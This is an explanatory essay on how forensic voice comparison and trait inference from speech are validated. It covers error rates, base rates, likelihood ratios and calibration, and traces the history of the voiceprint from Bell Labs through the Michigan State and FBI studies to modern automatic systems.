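# What forensic voice science teaches about validating machine inferences of hidden personal traits

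## Inferring identity and traits from speech, and what validation means

Forensic voice comparison assesses whether the unknown speaker in one recording is the known person in another. Police and courts need it when a voice is part of the evidence, such as in a ransom call or a covert recording. Trait inference is the related task of estimating a property of a person, such as age, regional origin, illness or honesty, from speech or text. Human experts have long done both, and software now does too. Some AI systems infer such traits about their users. Validating a method for either task means measuring how well it performs on cases with known answers that resemble the cases in which it will be used.

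A 1979 hoax shows why it matters which task an expert has carried out. John Humble sent English police a tape in which he claimed to be the Yorkshire Ripper, a serial killer they were hunting. The phonetician Stanley Ellis placed the accent in the Sunderland area but doubted the speaker's claim. As Robson and McDougall recount in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, police still diverted resources to finding the speaker, nicknamed "Wearside Jack". More than two decades later, DNA led them to Humble, a lifelong resident of Sunderland. Ellis had placed the accent correctly, but that did not show whether the speaker was the killer.

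### How a voice carries information about its owner

Speech begins with air from the lungs, which makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. The rate of vibration is called the fundamental frequency. Listeners hear it as pitch, and in ordinary adult speech it lies between about 80 and 300 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). The folds also produce energy at whole multiples of that rate, so a 100 Hz voice has harmonics at 200 Hz, 300 Hz and so on. This sound then passes through the vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose). The air in the tract resonates at certain frequencies, called formants, and transmits the harmonics near them more strongly than the rest.

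For a tract that is a plain tube of length L, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, Fitch, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, give a rough formula for the i-th formant, where c is the speed of sound:

F_i = (2i − 1) × c / 4L

If the speed of sound is 350 metres per second, a 17.5-centimetre tube has formants at 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. Lengthening the tube by a tenth lowers them all by roughly a tenth, which is why formants carry some information about body size. But speakers also constantly shift their formants by moving the tongue, lips and jaw to make different vowels.

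The two measurements that phoneticians rely on most reflect both anatomy and behaviour. Fundamental frequency, for example, depends on the length of the vocal folds, but it also rises when someone talks loudly. OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), a proposed standard from a US forensic standards organisation, describes averaging over long stretches of speech as a common remedy. Averaging evens out the effect of particular vowels, but not the effect of a cold.

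Lavan, Burton and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible voices*, list dozens of reasons why one person's voice varies, from talking to a pet to smoking for years. Background noise, distance from the microphone and phone-network compression add further variation to recordings. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, note that recordings of the same speaker also tend to differ more when they are made years apart. For example, Elizabeth II's vowels in her Christmas broadcasts shifted towards a more mainstream pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, use this example against the idea of the "voiceprint", a fixed vocal mark comparable to a fingerprint.

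Different people's voices also overlap. *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity* gives measurements for several clips from each of three speakers. Their average pitches were 204, 202 and 194 Hz, and the standard deviation across each speaker's clips was 12 to 15 Hz. The 10 Hz gap between the highest and lowest averages was smaller than the typical variation within any one speaker, so the pitch of a single clip would hardly separate them.

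Pitch is only one measurement. Lee, Keating and Kreiman (2019), in *Acoustic voice variation within and between speakers*, took 26 measurements from recordings of 50 women and 50 men, who each read five sentences twice a day on three days. They looked for the combinations of measurements that accounted for most of the variation, first for each speaker separately and then for the women and the men as groups. The main ways in which one person's voice changed from reading to reading were very similar to the main ways in which people differed from each other. The speakers were students reading aloud in a soundproofed booth, so everyday speech presumably varies more.

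Voices can still be useful as evidence of identity. In a comparison of neutral, positive, negative and pet-directed speech that Lavan and colleagues describe, the variation within speakers was large but did not exceed the variation between them. Variation within speakers does make it hard for people who don't know a voice to identify it. In another experiment from the same review, listeners sorted 30 clips, each about three seconds long, from a television show they had never seen. The clips came from two people, but listeners thought they heard between four and nine.

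### Questions about identity and questions about traits

Judging whether two recordings have the same speaker and inferring what a speaker is like both draw on the same acoustic material. OSAC separates individual-level characteristics from group-level ones such as regional accent, age and sex. Group-level characteristics help with identity by narrowing down who else could have been speaking. A clear mismatch is also strong evidence against a common speaker, since few people have mastered two regional accents. But group-level characteristics can't normally single out one person from everyone else who shares them.

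The two questions also differ in how their answers can be checked. Testing an inference requires ground truth, meaning a correct answer that is known independently. Ground truth about identity is easy to get, at least in research, because researchers can record people and note who is speaking. For traits, how easy it is to get depends heavily on the trait.

Age is a simple trait to validate because a birth record shows the speaker's true age. If a system estimates 45 for a speaker who is 52, it is off by seven years.

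Accent and origin are less clear-cut. A birthplace may be on record, but someone has to decide which accents count as the same. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) asked contributors to describe their own accents, and a linguist then standardised the answers, for example changing "Scottish (Fife)" to "Scottish English". The paper stresses that these labels "are not definitive" and that differences between accents are as much an issue of identity as of phonetics. *AccentCL* (2026) notes that accent labels typically follow political or national boundaries, and its own classifier merges closely related labels into broader regions. *Vox-Profile* (2025), a benchmark for inferring speaker traits, had to reconcile the different labelling conventions of 11 datasets. On the same recordings, a classifier could score 90% under one labelling scheme and much less under another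 without either score being wrong.

States of mind leave no direct record. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) points out that speaker identification has gold-standard labels, while emotion recognition often relies on what raters perceive. Suppose an actor tries to sound angry, listeners hear irritation, and the actor feels fine. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) treats the intended, perceived and felt emotions as distinct, each a legitimate target for a different study. Even if all the listeners agree on how a voice sounds, they may not know what the speaker feels.

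Researchers often measure depression with a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which asks how often nine symptoms, such as poor sleep, occurred over the past two weeks and scores each from 0 to 3. The voice models in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026) aim to produce scores that rise with the PHQ-9 total, and the paper describes totals of 0 to 9 as minimal to mild, 10 to 14 as moderate and 15 to 27 as severe. *DepressLLM* (2025), which applies a language model to people's personal narratives, counts totals of 5 and 6 as depressed, although the first paper would class them as minimal to mild. In cases with those scores, the model and two psychiatrists all judged the person normal, with a comment that the questionnaire had probably picked up symptoms unrelated to mood. In other cases, the psychiatrists suspected that a low score reflected under-reporting. *Depression Detection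 at the Point of Care* (2026) used questionnaires that patients completed during a medical visit, and concedes that the answers may reflect what patients disclosed at that moment more than a stable diagnosis. These problems don't make the PHQ-9 a bad questionnaire, but they mean that a model's results depend on how its developers chose to define depression.

Honesty is probably harder to validate, because it depends on what the speaker believed at the time. A researcher can tell volunteers to lie and will then know the right answer, but those volunteers have much less at stake than Humble had.

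### Error rates and base rates

Suppose the ground truth is sound and a system has to answer yes or no. A false positive is a yes when the truth is no, such as when the system mistakes two speakers for one or flags a healthy person as depressed. A false negative is a no when the truth is yes. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that get a yes, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that get a no. The two rates are worth keeping separate because a stricter threshold for answering yes lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff.

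Error rates also depend on whether the test is closed-set, where the right answer is always among the candidates, or open-set, where it may be missing and "none of these" is a possible answer. In a closed-set test, the system only has to pick the best match. Criminal cases are open-set because the police may have the wrong suspect, and a closed-set test can't measure how often a method picks someone when the real speaker is absent. Similarly, a trait classifier that must choose from a fixed list of accents mislabels any speaker whose accent isn't on the list.

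The base rate, meaning how common a trait is in the group being tested, matters just as much. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech datasets, cites a World Health Organization estimate that depression affects 3.8% of the world's population. A hypothetical voice test that misclassifies 10% of depressed people and 10% of everyone else would flag 500 people on a benchmark with 500 of each, 450 of them correctly. Among 1,000 people from the general population, 38 of them depressed, the same test would flag about 34 of the depressed people and 96 of the other 962, so only about one flag in four would be right.

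### What a likelihood ratio means

Unlike a yes-or-no answer, the likelihood ratio keeps information about how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true.

Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, work through an example with simulated data. The voice on a questioned recording has an average fundamental frequency of 99 Hz. For the band from 90 to 100 Hz, a histogram of the known speaker's recordings gives a value of 0.0360, and a histogram for adult men gives 0.0066. Dividing the first by the second gives 5.45, which means the measurement is about five and a half times as probable if the known speaker produced it than if some other man did. Narrower bands reduce the ratio to 3.57 and then to 3.00, and bell curves fitted to the same data give 3.12. The ratio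 therefore depends on modelling choices as well as on the voices, which is a good reason to test the whole system before relying on it.

The top of the fraction measures similarity and the bottom measures typicality. Two male voices at 120 Hz are similar, but the match means little because many men speak at that pitch. A match at 70 Hz means more because few men do. How unusual a pitch is depends on the relevant population, which is the group the speaker could have come from if the suspect is not the speaker. If an examiner mistakenly compared a man's voice with a sample of women's voices, an ordinary male pitch would look rare and the ratio would be misleadingly large.

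A likelihood ratio describes the evidence. Getting from there to the probability that the suspect was speaking requires a starting point, as Bayes' theorem in its odds form makes explicit:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

p(Hs)/p(Hd) × p(E|Hs)/p(E|Hd) = p(Hs|E)/p(Hd|E)

Hs is the proposition that both recordings come from the same speaker, Hd is the proposition that they come from different speakers, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given".

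Suppose a suspect and 1,000 other people are equally likely to have made a phone call, before considering the voice evidence. The prior odds that the suspect made it are 1 to 1,000. If an expert then reports a likelihood ratio of 100, the odds rise to 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10. The probability that the suspect made the call is therefore 1/11, or about 9%, even after fairly strong voice evidence.

To see why, suppose the evidence is a feature that the suspect's voice certainly has and that one in a hundred other voices shares. About ten of the 1,000 other people have it too, so the suspect is one of roughly eleven candidates.

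Reading the ratio as "100 to 1 that it's him", or as a 99% probability that he is the speaker, is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given the proposition as the probability of the proposition given the evidence. The reading would be right only if the prior odds were even. With ten other possible speakers instead of 1,000, the same ratio of 100 gives posterior odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%.

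For this reason Morrison and Enzinger argue that an expert should report only the likelihood ratio. The prior depends on the other evidence in the case, and weighing that evidence is the court's job. An expert who knew that evidence might let it influence the likelihood ratio, and the court would then count it twice.

The same equation applies to the invented depression test. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The base rate gives prior odds of 38 to 962, so the posterior probability is about 26%, which matches the earlier figure of one correct flag in four. Trait-inference software, however, usually has no court to supply the prior odds, so whoever deploys it has to supply the base rate or go without.

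### Calibration, and why benchmark accuracy is not validation

All of this arithmetic assumes that the system is well calibrated, meaning that the reported strength of its outputs matches their actual strength. In a well-calibrated system, ratios around 100 turn up about 100 times as often among same-speaker pairs as among different-speaker pairs, relative to the number of each. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well a system's outputs separate true cases from false ones. If someone squared every ratio from a well-calibrated system, the ranking of the pairs would stay the same, and so would discrimination. But the 100 in the phone-call example would become 10,000, and the probability that the suspect made the call would jump from 9% to 91% with no new evidence. A bank that only checks whether a caller's score clears a threshold can use uncalibrated scores, but a court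 needs calibrated ones. Forensic practitioners check for miscalibration with a score called Cllr and a graph called a Tippett plot.

High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't establish that a system is fit for a particular use. Yang and colleagues cite speaker-recognition systems with equal error rates of 0.87% and 0.39% on a standard test set (the equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the false-positive and false-negative rates are the same). These results are impressive, but only for the recordings and pairs of speakers tested. A criminal case might depend on four seconds of shouting over a bad phone line, in a dialect that the benchmark barely covers. Morrison and colleagues therefore call for test pairs in which one recording reflects the conditions of the questioned recording and the other reflects those of the known recording, with speakers who represent the relevant population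 and whose recordings weren't used in training. They recommend abandoning the comparison if an examiner can't find or create adequate test data. Trait inference needs the same match between test and use, and it also needs labels that measure the right thing. Perfect accuracy against PHQ-9 totals would show only that a model can predict those totals. According to *All I Hear is Noise*, most studies on detecting depression from speech and language still focus primarily on predictive accuracy.

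## The voiceprint and its error-rate studies, 1943 to 1986

The first attempt to identify speakers from pictures of their speech was a military project. During the Second World War, US forces wanted to recognise individual German radio operators by voice to help track troop movements, since an operator who turned up in a new sector had probably moved there with his unit. Hennessy (1970), in *An Analysis of Voiceprint Identification*, writes that Bell Telephone Laboratories took on the problem in 1941 and assigned five scientists to it, including Lawrence Kersta, who later made the "voiceprint" famous.

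C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp of Bell drafted a report on the method in 1943 and completed it in 1944. It stayed classified until 1960. Yang and colleagues, relying on archive material that Braun published in 2019, describe it as considerably more cautious than what came later. Gray and Kopp called their work preliminary. They knew that a speaker's patterns changed with the microphone, the transmission, mood and any attempt at disguise. They treated the voice as a product of speech habits, which can vary.

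Gray and Kopp wanted analysts to go beyond visual matching and interpret breathing, pitch, rhythm, speech rate, pauses, vowels and consonants together. An analyst would compare each new intercept with a file of known enemy speakers, then check the closest visual match by listening to the original recordings. They also suggested collecting figures on how often particular speech characteristics occur in the relevant population, which might eventually support a probability table. Such a table would have supplied the denominator of a likelihood ratio, the part that measures how typical a shared feature is.

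This work did not produce a tested method. Gray and Kopp reported no error rates or blind trials. They planned an experiment with repeated recordings and disguised voices but may never have completed it, and there is no evidence that anyone set up the group meant to try the method in the field.

### Kersta's simpler method

Kersta published his version in *Nature* in 1962. An examiner laid spectrograms of the same ten common words from two recordings side by side and judged by eye whether they matched. Yang and colleagues point out that this method dropped most of the wartime safeguards: the check by ear, the many separate measurements, the attention to recording conditions and the population figures. Kersta kept the comparison with fingerprints, which Gray and Kopp had used to explain how analysts might file and consult visual records, but he relied on the visual match itself to establish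 identity.

A spectrogram is a graph of sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and darker marks mean stronger sound. Formants appear as dark bands that bend as the speaker moves from one sound to the next. The spectrographs of the time replayed a short stretch of tape over and over while a filter moved up through the frequencies and a stylus darkened the paper wherever there was energy. Bell's engineers had designed the machine to bring out differences between words rather than between speakers, partly so that deaf people could read speech.

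*Voice Identification Research*, the Michigan State Police's report on a federally funded programme to check Kersta's results, describes the usual matching routine. The examiner quickly scanned all the known speakers' spectrograms, discarded those that looked clearly different from the unknown speaker's, then folded the rest and laid them over it. If the match was still unclear, the examiner counted similarities in features such as the average frequency and slope of the formants, the length of sounds and the patterns made by consonants like "s" and "f". Trainers told examiners to decide mainly by subjective impression, as they would with photographs of faces.

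In a closed-set test, the examiner chose the candidate with the most similarities. In an open-set test, the examiner also had to decide whether the best candidate was good enough, and the procedure set no minimum number of similarities. Differences were an even bigger problem. Kersta held that a speaker's repetitions of a word always share more features with each other than with another speaker's versions, so examiners who had found a match attributed any remaining differences to normal variation in one person's speech. That may often have been right, but examiners could give the same explanation when the match was wrong.

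Kersta, who titled a 1962 conference paper "Voiceprint-Identification Infallibility", reported that high-school girls with about a week's training made 99.65% correct identifications. The result has little bearing on a criminal case. The test was closed-set, so the right speaker was always among the choices. Kersta recorded each speaker in a single session, whereas police usually record a suspect some time after the crime. The speakers also said each word on its own, which keeps neighbouring sounds from altering it, whereas someone making an extortion call speaks in sentences. Kersta and others also claimed that ageing, lost teeth and disguise made essentially no difference, but they published no data to support this.

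Other researchers got much worse results. In a 1968 experiment by Kenneth Stevens and colleagues, observers had reference spectrograms from eight "familiar" speakers and had to decide whether 32 test spectrograms came from any of them. The observers mistook 31% of the strangers' spectrograms for a familiar speaker's when four of the 32 came from strangers, and 47% when 16 did. They made far fewer of these mistakes when they listened to the same speakers instead. But the observers had very little training, so the experiment is better evidence that the task is hard than that skilled examiners would fail.

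### The Michigan State study

Oscar Tosi, a speech scientist at Michigan State University, took Kersta's training course on behalf of the state police. He also analysed 200-odd trials in which nine of Kersta's trainees had to pick one speaker out of 50. They were wrong about 6% of the time, and individual error rates ranged from 0 to 14%. Tosi called the method promising but wanted an independent study under more realistic conditions. The US Department of Justice paid for one, which ran from 1968 to 1970. Tosi and his team published it in a scientific journal in 1972, and the Michigan State Police volume contains a detailed account.

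The team recorded 250 male students, all native speakers of general American English, in two sessions a month apart. The students said nine common words ("it", "is", "on", "you", "and", "the", "I", "to" and "me") in isolation, in fixed sentences and in varying sentences. The team recorded some speech directly onto tape and some through a quiet or noisy telephone line. They also varied the number of known speakers (10, 20 or 40), the number of repetitions of each word, and whether the known and unknown recordings came from the same session. In a third of the trials, the examiners knew the right speaker was among the candidates. In another third he was present but they didn't know it, and in the last third he was absent.

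Those variables gave 486 kinds of task. Each of nine panels of one to three examiners did every kind four times with nine words and four times with six, for a total of 486 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 34,992 comparisons. (Yang and colleagues give 34,996.) Each comparison was a search through 10 to 40 known speakers and took about 15 minutes.

The 29 examiners answered newspaper advertisements, passed a screening test and trained for about a month. They never heard the voices. Each panel had to agree on an answer even if its members were unsure, and each member then rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

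The conditions made an enormous difference, as these results from the nine-word half of the study show:

| Task | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Right speaker always present, same session, isolated words | 0.51% |
| Right speaker possibly absent, a month apart, isolated words | 9.62% |
| Right speaker possibly absent, a month apart, same sentences | 14.35% |
| Right speaker possibly absent, a month apart, different sentences | 18.26% |

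The conditions in the first row closely resemble Kersta's test, and the examiners made five mistakes in 972 trials. Tosi's team concluded that they had confirmed Kersta's figures, but added that this kind of trial had no direct application to forensic work. The error rate in the last row is about 36 times the rate in the first.

Across all tasks in that half of the study, examiners were wrong in about 5% of trials when the recordings came from the same session and 12% when they were a month apart. Increasing the number of known speakers from 10 to 40 raised the error rate from about 7% to 10%. The telephone lines made no significant difference.

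According to Yang and colleagues, the published error rates under forensic-like conditions were about 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations. The police volume has similar figures in the last row of the table, 6.43% and 11.83%. Both are percentages of all 1,944 trials in that row, but the right speaker was absent from half of those trials, so false eliminations were possible only in the other half.

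In the 972 trials that included the matching speaker, examiners missed the match in 230 (23.66%) and picked the wrong person in another 52. In the 972 trials without him, they picked an innocent person in about 73 (7.5%). The chance of missing a true match was therefore twice the headline figure. Tosi's team reported the 23.66% but said the trials that always included a match didn't fit any forensic model, presumably because real examiners don't know whether a match exists. The figure is still needed to estimate how often the method would clear a guilty caller.

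In the second half of the study, the error rate in the hardest condition fell to 14.84%, even though examiners had six words to work with instead of nine. By then they had eight months of practice, and the team had been showing them their mistakes. The later results also come from only the 15 of 29 examiners who remained. Those who left were generally less motivated and often complained of boredom.

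### How abstention changes an error rate

Examiners in real cases can decline to give an opinion, but a forced-choice test requires a decision on every comparison. Tosi's team used the confidence ratings to estimate how much declining would reduce errors. About 60% of the wrong decisions had ratings on the uncertain half of the scale, so dropping the uncertain decisions would leave about 40% of the errors. Multiplying the published error rates by that share gives 0.4 × 6% = 2.4% false identifications and 0.4 × 13% = 5.2% false eliminations. The published estimates were about 2% and 5%, with examiners deciding only 74% of comparisons.

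In every 100 comparisons, examiners who were forced to choose got about 19 wrong and 81 right. Letting them abstain removed 26 of these decisions, of which about 11 would have been wrong and 15 right. The examiners' doubts were therefore informative, since they doubted more than half of their wrong answers but less than a fifth of their right ones.

This leaves 74 decisions, seven or eight of them wrong. The error rate is therefore about 10% of those decisions, made up of roughly 3% false identifications and 7% false eliminations. The estimates of 2% and 5% appear to be shares of all 100 comparisons, including the 26 with no answer. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a court that hears an examiner give a definite opinion needs the error rate among definite opinions.

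The estimate also assumes that examiners would have abstained in exactly the cases where they rated themselves uncertain, which nobody had tested. Professionals might abstain more often than the study's examiners to protect their reputations, or less often under pressure from detectives.

An examiner can lower their error rate without becoming more skilled by answering only the easiest cases. Suppose an examiner makes 2 mistakes in 100 easy comparisons and 30 in 100 hard ones. The error rate is 16% if the examiner answers all 200 and 2% if the examiner declines the hard ones. A reported error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of cases decided, and it applies only to the kinds of cases examiners were willing to decide.

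Graded conclusions also make errors harder to count. *Person Authentication by Voice*, by Bonastre, Bimbot and colleagues, describes a seven-point scale that a professional body adopted in 1991, running from "identification" through "inconclusive" to "elimination". The two definite conclusions are rare. If an examiner reports a "probable identification" and the suspect turns out to be innocent, someone has to decide whether to count that as an error.

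### Objections, replies and the 1979 review

In 1970, before the Michigan State results came out, Richard Bolt and five other speech scientists objected to the use of voiceprints in court. They argued that spectrograms of the same words could vary visibly within one speaker and look similar across different speakers. They stressed that examiners' error rates depended heavily on the task, the words compared and the design of the experiment. In their view, nobody had yet validated the method with controlled experiments.

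Their objection to the fingerprint analogy was particularly important because much of the voiceprint's persuasiveness came from that analogy. The ridges on a finger stay essentially the same, and examiners' mistakes come from smudged or partial prints. But a person's voice changes from one utterance to the next, so even a perfect recording captures only one way the speaker might have said a word. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute, who reviewed the evidence for the Michigan State Police, added that a spectrogram loses detail, so two slightly different utterances can look the same on paper. They reproduced two very similar spectrograms of the word "you", each from a different, arbitrarily chosen speaker.

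In their report, Tosi's team replied to Bolt's group. They accepted that their conditions differed from those of real cases, but argued that most of the differences favoured the professional examiner. Police usually have a few suspects to compare, not millions of people. A professional can take as much time as needed, ask for more recordings, listen to the voices as well as look at spectrograms, and decline to give an opinion. The study's examiners earned an hourly wage and faced no consequences for a mistake, whereas a professional's mistake could ruin a career or an innocent person's life.

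These are reasonable points, and the Stevens experiment gave some support to the one about listening. But the team hadn't tested professionals working this way, so the size of the improvement was a guess. Real cases can also be harder than the experiment, which included no disguised voices and no gap longer than a month. The team itself called for research on both. Even a small group of suspects can be hard to tell apart, because police might suspect someone precisely because he sounds like the caller, or have to choose between two brothers.

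The same police volume reports two less favorable experiments from the university's School of Criminal Justice. Two students did the matching, one who had worked on Tosi's project and one who had seven years' experience in law enforcement but had learned the technique informally. They averaged 70% correct in a test with 20 speakers. In a second test, the researchers recorded 84 people at a cashier's window, with typewriters and conversation in the background, and accuracy fell to 59%. With only two examiners, the experiments couldn't separate the effect of realistic recordings from the effect of poor training. Hennessy, whose thesis reports the experiments in full, concluded that further research was needed to establish the method's reliability and validity.

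The School of Criminal Justice blamed the training, and its guidelines for police were more optimistic than its results. In the guidelines, the school attributed to Tosi the view that a properly trained examiner could expect an error rate of 1% in actual cases. Tosi's discussion of actual cases does not include that figure. It apparently came from the closed-set trials, which his team had said did not apply to forensic work.

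The dispute continued after the full study appeared, and Bolt and the same five colleagues published a second paper in 1973. Meanwhile, some courts had begun to admit voiceprint evidence and others had rejected it. Thirty years later, Bonastre and colleagues cited the 1973 paper among the works supporting their conclusion that no method could establish with certainty who was speaking.

In 1976 the FBI asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the method. The academy's research arm, the National Research Council, appointed a committee with experts in acoustics, speech, engineering and law. The committee's 1979 report lists both Bolt and Tosi as authors, so its conclusions are hard to attribute to one side of the dispute.

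Koenig, an FBI special agent, summarised the report for the bureau's law-enforcement magazine. The committee accepted that voices and spectrograms carry some information about identity, but found that theory and data did not adequately support the method's central assumption that speech varies less, or differently, within one person than between people. Accuracy depended on the voices, the recordings, the equipment, the examiner's skill and what the examiner knew about the case. This last factor weakens Tosi's reply, since a professional who works closely with detectives may learn whom they suspect.

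The available error rates covered only a few of the many combinations of conditions that arise in real cases. The committee therefore urged great caution in forensic use and recommended more research, objective tests of examiners and a national system for certifying them. It took no position on whether courts should admit the evidence, but said that if they did, someone should explain the method's limits to the judge or jury.

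### Whether casework can supply an error rate

Real cases contain exactly the recordings that examiners have to judge, unlike unrealistic experiments, but it is difficult to find out which judgments were right. The committee thought that "objectively justified error rates are virtually impossible to determine" for most of the forensic experience reported by 1979.

The Michigan State Police had already tried to learn from 291 of their own cases, in which their examiners compared 673 voices. The examiners identified 105 people, eliminated 172 and reached no definite opinion on the other 396. Thirty of the people they identified later confessed or made admissions. The police found no proof that they had identified the wrong person, but they had no confession to check the other 75 identifications against, so this doesn't mean that the error rate was zero. In his own summary, Tosi counts only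 88 positive identifications and adds that most of those people later admitted guilt or were convicted on other evidence.

Confessions are also an imperfect check. A suspect who hears that a scientific test has matched his voice has a new reason to confess, whether or not he is guilty, so the confession may not be independent of the voice evidence. Eliminations are even harder to check, because the police might well have stopped investigating anyone the examiners wrongly cleared.

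The best-known casework figures come from Koenig's 1986 survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners. Yang and colleagues report that the examiners reached a decision in 34.8% of the comparisons, with a false-identification rate of 0.31% and a false-elimination rate of 0.53%. These error rates look far better than Tosi's, and supporters of the method relied on them heavily.

Examiners in the FBI survey reached a decision in 696 of 2,000 comparisons, or 34.8%. The two reported error rates fit whole numbers of mistakes only if false identifications are divided by all identifications and false eliminations by all eliminations. That gives one false identification among about 320 identifications and two false eliminations among about 375 eliminations, so the error rates rest on three known mistakes. Even if the FBI had known the truth in every case, one error in 320 would be compatible with a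 true false-identification rate of up to about 1.7%, using a 95% confidence interval.

The more serious problem is that the FBI presumably didn't know the truth in every case. Yang and colleagues don't explain in their summary how the three mistakes were discovered, but a mistake in casework normally becomes known only if other evidence exposes it, such as another person's confession. If 16 of the 320 identifications had been wrong, an error rate of 5%, but later evidence had exposed only one, the survey would still have reported 0.31%.

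Exposure could easily be that rare. Police tend to request a comparison when they already suspect someone, and a positive result gives them less reason to look for anyone else. It may also help convict the suspect, and the conviction could then seem to confirm the identification. The survey's figures are therefore best read as rates of discovered error. If the three discovered mistakes were real, these decisions included at least three errors, but the survey doesn't show how many more there may have been.

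A casework survey could produce a proper error rate if it covered only cases where independent evidence established who was speaking, and if the examiners hadn't known about that evidence. Those cases might not be typical, but researchers could score the examiners' answers. The FBI's survey lacked this check, so it can't show why the FBI's error rates were so much lower than Tosi's. The FBI's examiners may well have made fewer mistakes, because they could listen to the recordings and they abstained in 65% of comparisons, against 26% in Tosi's estimate. It is also possible that many of their mistakes were never discovered.

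At the time of Koenig's article on the 1979 report, the FBI compared voices only to guide investigations and would not give expert testimony on the results, despite its low error rates.

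## Likelihood ratios and validation under case conditions, 1998 to 2021

The FBI's survey couldn't produce a proper error rate because nobody knew the right answer in most of its cases. Automatic speaker comparison, in which software turns recordings into numbers and scores how well they match, made it much easier to test a method on pairs with known answers. A laboratory can run thousands of these pairs under conditions it chooses without tiring human examiners.

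Morrison and colleagues date the growth of research and casework with likelihood ratios to around 2000. Older methods remained in use. In a 2016 INTERPOL survey that Morrison and Enzinger cite, 20 of 44 law-enforcement agencies with speaker-recognition capabilities used automatic systems under human supervision, and 21 still compared spectrograms.

### From a recording to a likelihood ratio

E3FS3 is an open-code system that Aston University and its partners developed for research and casework. Weber, Enzinger and colleagues (2022), in *Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System*, describe how it gets from two recordings to a likelihood ratio:

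1. A practitioner marks the stretches where the speaker of interest is talking, and software removes the silences.
2. The software measures the energy in 40 frequency bands, using a 25-millisecond window that moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time. A minute of speech gives about 6,000 sets of 40 numbers.
3. A neural network condenses these measurements into 512 numbers, however long the recording is. This list is the speaker embedding (in this type of system, an "x-vector").
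4. A statistical step reduces the 512 numbers to 120, keeping the combinations that best separate speakers and playing down differences in recording conditions.
5. A second statistical model compares the embeddings of the two recordings and produces a score.
6. A calibration model converts the score into a likelihood ratio.

The network learned to identify the speaker in about a million recordings of roughly 6,000 people. The embedding is the set of numbers it computes in the layer just before its output. These numbers don't correspond directly to pitch, formants or anything else a phonetician would measure.

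The score has to reflect typicality as well as similarity. In the model that produces it, each speaker has an average embedding, these averages vary across the population, and a speaker's recordings vary around that speaker's average. To compute the score, the model divides the probability of the two embeddings if they come from the same speaker by their probability if they come from two speakers picked at random.

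A simplified example with one number instead of 120 shows the effect. Suppose speakers' averages follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each speaker's recordings follow a bell curve around that speaker's average with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both recordings measure 0, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7. If both measure 2, it is about 6.9, because fewer speakers have averages near 2. If one measures 0 and the other 2, it is about 0.1.

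In theory, this output is already a likelihood ratio. But with 120 dimensions the model has a huge number of quantities to estimate, and its raw output can be much too strong or too weak. Practitioners therefore treat it as an uncalibrated score. Calibration came into forensic voice comparison around 2007, and the standard technique is logistic regression, which uses pairs with known answers to find the two numbers, a and b, that best convert scores into ratios:

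log LR = a + b × score

Suppose a is −1 and b is 0.5, with logarithms to base 10. Without calibration, a raw score of 4 would mean a likelihood ratio of 10,000. Calibration turns the score into −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, which is a ratio of 10. Adding a corrects scores that are all too high or too low, and multiplying by b corrects scores that are all too extreme or too close to neutral.

The values of a and b depend on the recordings the pairs came from. Noise and phone compression change the scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs, so a calibration model trained on clean recordings can give badly wrong likelihood ratios for a noisy call.

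### Scoring the ratios

Brümmer and du Preez introduced the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, in 2006. It gives each test pair a penalty that depends on how far its ratio points in the wrong direction:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

A system that always outputs a likelihood ratio of 1 gets a penalty of log₂(2) = 1 on every pair, so its Cllr is 1. It is useless but harmless, because multiplying the prior odds by 1 leaves them unchanged. A perfect system would score 0.

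Here is a test with only four pairs:

| True answer | Likelihood ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker | 10 | log₂(1.1) = 0.14 |
| Same speaker | 0.5 | log₂(3) = 1.58 |
| Different speakers | 0.1 | log₂(1.1) = 0.14 |
| Different speakers | 2 | log₂(3) = 1.58 |

The average penalty is 0.86 for both the same-speaker and the different-speaker pairs, so Cllr is also 0.86. Half the ratios point the wrong way, but only weakly, and the system is slightly better than nothing. If the 0.5 had been 0.001, the penalty for that pair would be log₂(1,001) = 9.97, the same-speaker average would rise to 5.05, and Cllr would rise to 2.96. The system would still get two of the four pairs wrong, but one of the wrong ratios would be so strongly misleading that a court would do better to ignore the system.

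Cllr can be split into a part due to imperfect discrimination and a part due to imperfect calibration. To separate them, analysts use the known answers to recalibrate the test's likelihood ratios as well as possible without changing their order. The Cllr that remains is the part due to imperfect discrimination, and the amount removed is the part due to imperfect calibration.

Calibration can fail to carry over to new material. In *WeDefense* (2026), a toolkit for detecting fake audio, calibration reduced one detector's Cllr from 4.143 to 0.538 on the dataset used to train the calibration model. On a separate evaluation dataset, the same calibration model reduced it from 5.919 to 0.914, which left the detector barely useful.

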